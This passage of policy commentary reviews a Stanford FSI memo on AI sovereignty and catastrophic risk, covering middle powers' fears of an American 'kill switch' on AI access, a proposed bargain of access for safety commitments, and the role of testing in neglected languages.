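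Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, is the only one of the three that directly addresses how sovereignty relates to catastrophic risk. It concludes that sovereignty debates in middle powers and emerging economies rarely focus on shared large-scale threats, and that the blocking of Anthropic's models strengthened fears of an American "kill switch" more than fears of the models. These conclusions are informed expert opinion rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the budgets.

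The memo, written to help American strategy, proposes a bargain in which the United States guarantees access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. It acknowledges that many governments don't trust American guarantees, especially since June, and that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because companies will then find other suppliers. The bargain works best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy.

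That leaves out most of the countries with the least control over AI. They might have more to offer than the memo suggests, because tests in neglected languages may give early warnings that Washington could use. Kenya already does a little of this testing through the network of institutes, and it would cost far less than a data centre.
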